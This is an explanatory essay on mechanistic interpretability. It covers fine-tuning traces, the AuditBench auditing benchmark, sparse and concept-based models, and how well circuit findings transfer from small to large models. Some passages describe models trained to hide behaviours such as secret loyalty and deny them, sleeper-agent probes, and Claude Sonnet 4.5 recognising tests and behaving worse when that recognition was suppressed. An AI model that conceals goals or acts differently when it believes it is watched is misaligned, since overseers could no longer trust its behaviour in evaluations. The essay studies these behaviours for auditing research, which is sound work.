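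The researchers gave each pair of models the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the results:

> trace = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Suppose fine-tuning adds one fixed pattern to every activation, as well as changes that depend on the text. Averaging over thousands of unrelated samples mostly cancels the text-dependent changes and leaves the fixed pattern.

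Minder and colleagues could often tell from the trace what the model had been fine-tuned on. They used tools that translate activations into words, and also added a stronger version of the trace to the model while it wrote. One model had been trained on lists of numbers that made it prefer cats. When they strengthened its trace and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke turned to cats. A model trained on false facts about baking produced the word "culinary".

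They then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. This agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

They attribute the trace to every fine-tuning example being about the same topic. If all the documents are about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more likely in every context, without learning when the topic is relevant. Consistent with this, removing the trace made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well.

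This is a serious problem for testing interpretability methods on such models, because a tool might appear to uncover a hidden goal when it has only detected that the model leans towards one topic. Minder and colleagues did not test Anthropic's sleeper-agent models, so their result doesn't show that Anthropic's probes relied on a similar trace. They also caution that mixing in other data may not remove every artefact of narrow training.

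Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark that deliberately varies how models are trained. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to the user too much or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An auditing agent then used various tools to try to discover each model's hidden behaviour.

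The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder. Minder and colleagues trained 20 of their 33 models on synthetic documents, so their results may come disproportionately from model organisms that are easier to audit.

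The most effective tools in AuditBench used other language models to write a wide range of prompts for the model being investigated. This approach relies on the model's behaviour and needs no explanation of its internals. A tool that reads activations should therefore have to outperform it, preferably on models trained in several ways.

### Making a network easier to explain

Researchers can also let training determine the mechanism but restrict the network so that the mechanism should be easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most weights throughout a language model to be zero. A zero weight is in effect a missing connection, so each component connects to fewer others.

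One study compared sparse models with ordinary dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, it pruned both kinds to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only those few components severely damaged performance on the task, so no other part of the model fully replaced them.

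Sparsity reduces what a model can do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) says only that sparse models retain "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold figure doesn't measure this loss, because it compares models that predict text equally well. A fair estimate would compare sparse and dense models trained with the same amount of computing power.

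Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse one alongside an existing dense one. They connected the models' layers with "bridges", linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's. They trained the pair so that text could pass through some layers of each and still produce good predictions.

If this works, a sparse layer can replace a dense one on ordinary text. The two layers may still compute their results differently, just as two different methods of addition can be interchangeable. Better evidence of a shared method would come from finding a circuit in the sparse model, using a bridge to change the corresponding activations in the dense model, and checking whether the dense model's answers change as expected from the circuit, including on unusual inputs.

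Later work suggests that the explanations themselves don't carry over easily. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones, including the ordinary language model Pythia-70M. The paper expresses hope that its method will become useful for dense models once someone finds a better way to divide up their weights.

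In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a larger model with a different restriction, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B from Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They added a module just before the model's output to represent these concepts, and a separate channel for whatever the concepts miss. Each token's score is the exact sum of the contributions from the module and the channel, and researchers can strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

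Guide Labs reports that the module accounts for 4% of the parameters and that the performance lost by including it did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also reports that interpretability, by its measures, improved with scale. All of these results come from the model's developer, which also chose the measures.

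They still provide some evidence that a usable model can have an interpretable part built in. But the concepts sit between the transformer's layers and its output, so they explain the last step much better than the steps before it. If the model completed "36 + 59 =" with 95, the module could show that concepts related to arithmetic had raised the score for the answer 95, but not how the earlier layers had added the numbers.

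## What would justify extending a finding from a small model to a large one?

Researchers who plant a mechanism in a test network can at least describe how the network differs from an ordinary model. Researchers who study one ordinary small model and then write about "language models" often can't describe how theirs differs from the rest, because they haven't said which models they mean. This is a sampling problem. A psychologist who tests forty students and writes about human memory needs some reason to think the students resemble other people.

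Trott argues that interpretability research has no agreed way to justify extending a finding from a small model to a large one. Changing a network's architecture, starting weights or training data could change the mechanism. The available models also aren't a representative sample of possible ones, since companies and research groups mostly build them for their own purposes.

### What more networks can show

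Part of the problem is statistical. Researchers can train the same architecture on the same data from several sets of random starting weights, called seeds. If a fraction p of all such networks would learn a certain mechanism, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all have it is pⁿ. If all n do have it, a researcher can reject, at the usual 5% level, any p for which pⁿ is below 0.05.

| Networks examined, all with the mechanism | Values of p the researcher can reject |
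|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% |
| 3 | Below 37% |
| 9 | Below 72% |
| 59 | Below 95% |

Finding a mechanism in one network shows only that it isn't very rare among networks made the same way. Even testing 59 seeds of a small model gives no statistical grounds for a claim about a model a hundred times larger, because the sample contains no models of that size. Such a claim is an extrapolation, and it needs either a trend across sizes or a reason to think that training would produce the same mechanism in the larger model.

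### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

A claim that two networks share a mechanism also needs a definition of "share". The sixth head in a layer has no special role, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott takes his answer from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across animals by their function, their connections and the genes they express. He proposes five respects in which mechanisms might correspond:

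| Respect | What the two networks have in common |
|---|---|
| Function | Some of their components do the same job |
| Development | The components appear at a similar point in training |
| Position | The components sit at a similar depth |
| Relation | The components interact with others in the same way |
| Configuration | The components occupy a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations |

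Trott considers a match in function the only strict requirement, though matches in other respects would strengthen the case. For a claim about mechanism, a match in relation, meaning how a component interacts with others, seems nearly as important. Two networks might both have a head that copies names, but if different components determine which name the head copies, the networks find the answer in different ways.

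He tried out the scheme on a simple case, heads that attend to the previous token. Induction circuits depend on such heads. He examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. For each head, he measured how much attention each token in a set of English stories gave to the token before it, and averaged the results:

> score = average, over every token after the first, of its attention to the previous token

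In all four model sizes, high-scoring heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all 36 networks explained 95% of the variation in the top head's score. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores.

The heads' position varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and there was little agreement between model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for heads that help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. Across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, the ability followed much the same course, but the layer containing the key heads differed.

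Pythia models all train on the same text, which may explain the shared timing, so a model trained on other text might not follow it. Trott also points out that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. His results are therefore good evidence that the heads develop similarly across models, but not yet that they serve the same function.

### Circuits from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

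Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested function in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. Their four tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

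Individual heads changed roles during training, while the model's performance stayed fairly stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, just as a different head took it up.

To find out whether the algorithm had survived these changes, the researchers divided the indirect-object circuit into steps. For each step they calculated

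> share = effect of disabling the expected heads ÷ effect of disabling everything that could act at that step

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares changed little once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. So function and relation carried over fairly well across this 17-fold range of sizes, even though the heads responsible changed.

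The circuits were not identical. The 160-million-parameter model used no duplicate token heads, while other sizes did. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped produce it in the Pythia models. A share of 50% is also consistent with a second mechanism that the researchers weren't looking for.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, which probably favoured consistent findings across model sizes. All but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well, and a larger model would gain little from replacing a method that already works. The researchers warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that their results cover only one family of models.

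The evidence is less encouraging for transfer between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits differ between architectures in language models with about a billion parameters. If the same is true above 70 billion, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4. The paper suggests looking instead for regularities shared by a class of models, such as reliance on heads that attend to the previous token.

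### Predicting a larger model's circuit

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* describes an attempt to predict which components matter in a larger model based on which ones matter in a smaller model. The researchers first scored each attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance to a task. They then trained a mapping from these scores to scores for the larger model's components. In the strictest test, they trained the mapping on five tasks and applied it to a sixth.

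They rated a predicted circuit by its faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes. These are their best results for multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how far the prediction moved from the score of an untrained, random conversion towards the score of a direct search in the larger model:

| Models | Random conversion | Prediction | Direct search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
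| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | All |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The paper reports higher recovery figures because it divides the prediction's score by the direct-search score without subtracting the random score. By that measure, the prediction from 1B to 8B recovers 50%, but a random conversion would recover about 25%.

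The success from 1B to 3B is also less impressive than it looks, because the direct search did badly in the 3B model, scoring between 0.25 and 0.28 on addition, subtraction and indirect objects, hardly better than random. The paper suggests that such searches work better in smaller models, which would make a small model a useful guide to a larger one. Control experiments support a modest version of this claim. When the researchers shuffled the small model's scores among its components, the predictions got worse on every task, so knowing which components mattered in the small model helped.

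However, the researchers trained the conversion by intervening on the larger model. They did not predict its circuit from the small model alone.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Sometimes small models can't do the task being studied, so there is no finding to extend. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. They also failed when the question only asked which option matched a given word.

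The usual tools worked at this size. The researchers found that 45 of the more than 5,000 attention heads and MLPs accounted for 80% of the total direct effect favouring the right letter. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

They looked most closely at the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. Their hypothesis was that these heads look for the Nth item in a list. On ordinary questions, they could compress the information the heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without making the heads less effective. They then changed the prompts:

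| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | The compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 instead of letters | The model itself did badly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads therefore seem to use something like an item's place in a list, along with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues call their explanation partial, and they could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when they measured total effects.

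The study is now three years old, but *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* reports that circuit searches in models much larger than 8 billion parameters are still rare. Researchers have since found arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 70B and traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Anthropic swapped one intermediate concept for another, such as "ant" for "spider", the swap worked more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. None of this work tested a detailed prediction made in advance from a small model.

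Varying the prompts is still necessary in larger models. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the circuit for two did not handle three.

### A transfer study for an invented claim

Suppose researchers have studied a language model with 160 million parameters. They claim that when it reads "apple, pear, plum, fig. The third item is", some attention heads mark each item with its number in the list, and a later head finds the item marked 3 and copies it. They think a 70-billion-parameter model does the same.

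Researchers should write down their prediction before they examine the large model. In Trott's terms, they might predict that the two models will correspond in function and relation, with some heads writing the marks and others reading them, but not in position. They should also decide in advance how to search for the marks, how many heads the search may select and what result would count as a failure. A large model has thousands of heads, so a search without limits will probably find some that seem to fit.

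The plan should also specify what replaces an activation when researchers remove it. *Case Studies* notes that the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness fell from 87% to below 50% when Miller and colleagues used other removal methods.

Next, the researchers should repeat the test on several seeds of the small model and on some intermediate sizes. If the predicted interventions worked 90% of the time at 160 million parameters, 70% at 1 billion and 40% at 8 billion, the trend would be a reason to expect failure at 70 billion, even if the marks were present in every model.

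The prompts have to distinguish the claim from simpler alternatives. If every list has four one-word items, the third item is always the fifth token (counting commas) and always second from the end. Other lists separate these possibilities:

| List | Third item | Fifth token | Second item from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, pear, plum, fig | plum | plum | plum |
| apple, ripe green pear, plum, fig | plum | pear | plum |
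| apple, pear, plum, fig, lime | plum | plum | fig |

A model that always answers "plum" isn't using either shortcut, but it may not be using the marks either. To test that, the researchers could swap the marks on "pear" and "plum". If the model uses them, it should now give "pear" as the third item and "plum" as the second, while the fourth should still be "fig". If the fourth answer changes too, the swap has probably disturbed more than the marks. The researchers should also run the same analysis on a null model and swap activations along random directions, to check that neither gives the same result.

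### How much does the explanation have to cover?

Finally, the researchers should report what share of the behaviour they have explained. One way to measure this is to replace the components with a calculation that does only what the explanation says they do, and then compare losses:

> share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the replacement) ÷ (baseline loss − full model's loss)

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant guessed that a program doing strict induction would recover only 10–20% of the loss from removing an induction head. Another offered a more successful case, a head in GPT-2 small that mainly suppresses copying. Copy suppression explained 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, while a more specific version of that explanation accounted for 30–40%.

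Two participants disagreed about how much of a model's reduction in loss an explanation must recover. Suppose the baseline loss is 7.0, a small model's loss is 2.1 and a large model's is 2.0. An explanation that reproduced only what the small model does would recover 4.9 of the large model's 5.0 reduction, or 98%, while missing everything that the large model does better. For similar reasons, one participant thought that explanations of large models might need to reach about 99%. The other replied that a better model may differ mainly in a few crucial places, rather than being slightly better everywhere.

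If a large model handles inputs that the small one doesn't, a transfer study should report a separate score for those inputs. Suppose the small model's mechanism explains 90% of the large model's performance on short lists, but only 20% on long lists or lists whose items contain commas, which only the large model handles. The mechanism would then have carried over to the large model but would explain little of the large model's additional ability.

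### The dispute over toy models

Such a study would take a lot of work, and researchers disagree about whether findings from toy models justify it. The best defence of toy work is that it shows what understanding a network requires and where methods fail. For example, researchers could count the competing explanations of an XOR network only because the network was so small.

If someone claims that an explanation must be right because it passes a certain test, one tiny network with two incompatible explanations that both pass is enough to refute the claim, even if the network doesn't resemble a large one. This counterexample doesn't show how often the test misleads researchers in large models.

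Some abilities appear only in large models, as choosing the right letter on multiple-choice questions did in the Chinchilla family, but other findings from small models could still extend to large ones. Geneticists learned about heredity from peas without supposing that peas have every human trait, though they then had to check which principles held in other species. *Case Studies* rates superposition as validated only in toy models, and calls the gap between toy results and confirmation in real models the field's central challenge.

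Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that large models have short mechanistic explanations. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might fit in a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller.

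Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers a similar objection by noting that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. That is a reason for optimism, but a deterministic system can still be too complicated to summarise. A better reply is that researchers don't need to summarise the whole model, because one behaviour may have a short explanation even if the whole model does not.

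Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that simplifying a model loses the rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. This objection is harder to answer. They cite the Chinchilla study as evidence that the components Lieberum and colleagues found did worse after a slight change of format. That overstates the problem, since changing the separators made no significant difference. But the explanation did fall short when the labels changed, and a safety team would want to know about that. Testing on unusual prompts and reporting the share explained would at least show how much the simplification had lost.

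Some researchers would prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule. Findings from this approach can also fail to transfer. For example, some probes meant to detect whether a statement is true failed when the statements contained "not".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations. It learned more by testing its prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false. The team now recommends tying each project to a "proxy task", a measurable goal in current models that stands in for a more important one. Nanda,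 who had worked on both the modular addition network and the Chinchilla study, presented the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

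Potts had written in August 2025 that he knew of no success story for interpretability in AI safety. The Sonnet result is a good candidate for one. But the researchers didn't need a detailed mechanism or a toy model to get it, so it supports the pragmatic approach more than reverse engineering.

Critics worry that this approach will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete on task scores with simpler methods that ignore the model's internals, so only work that scores well survives. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

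The post partly answers this by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing. The team also says reverse engineering has some use, but as one bet among several.

By this definition, the prediction about swapping "pear" and "plum" would qualify as a proxy task, so toy work and the pragmatic approach are compatible. The remaining disagreement is over how long researchers should explore before they need such a test. The DeepMind team aims for about two weeks, which is very little time for someone still working out what a good explanation would look like.
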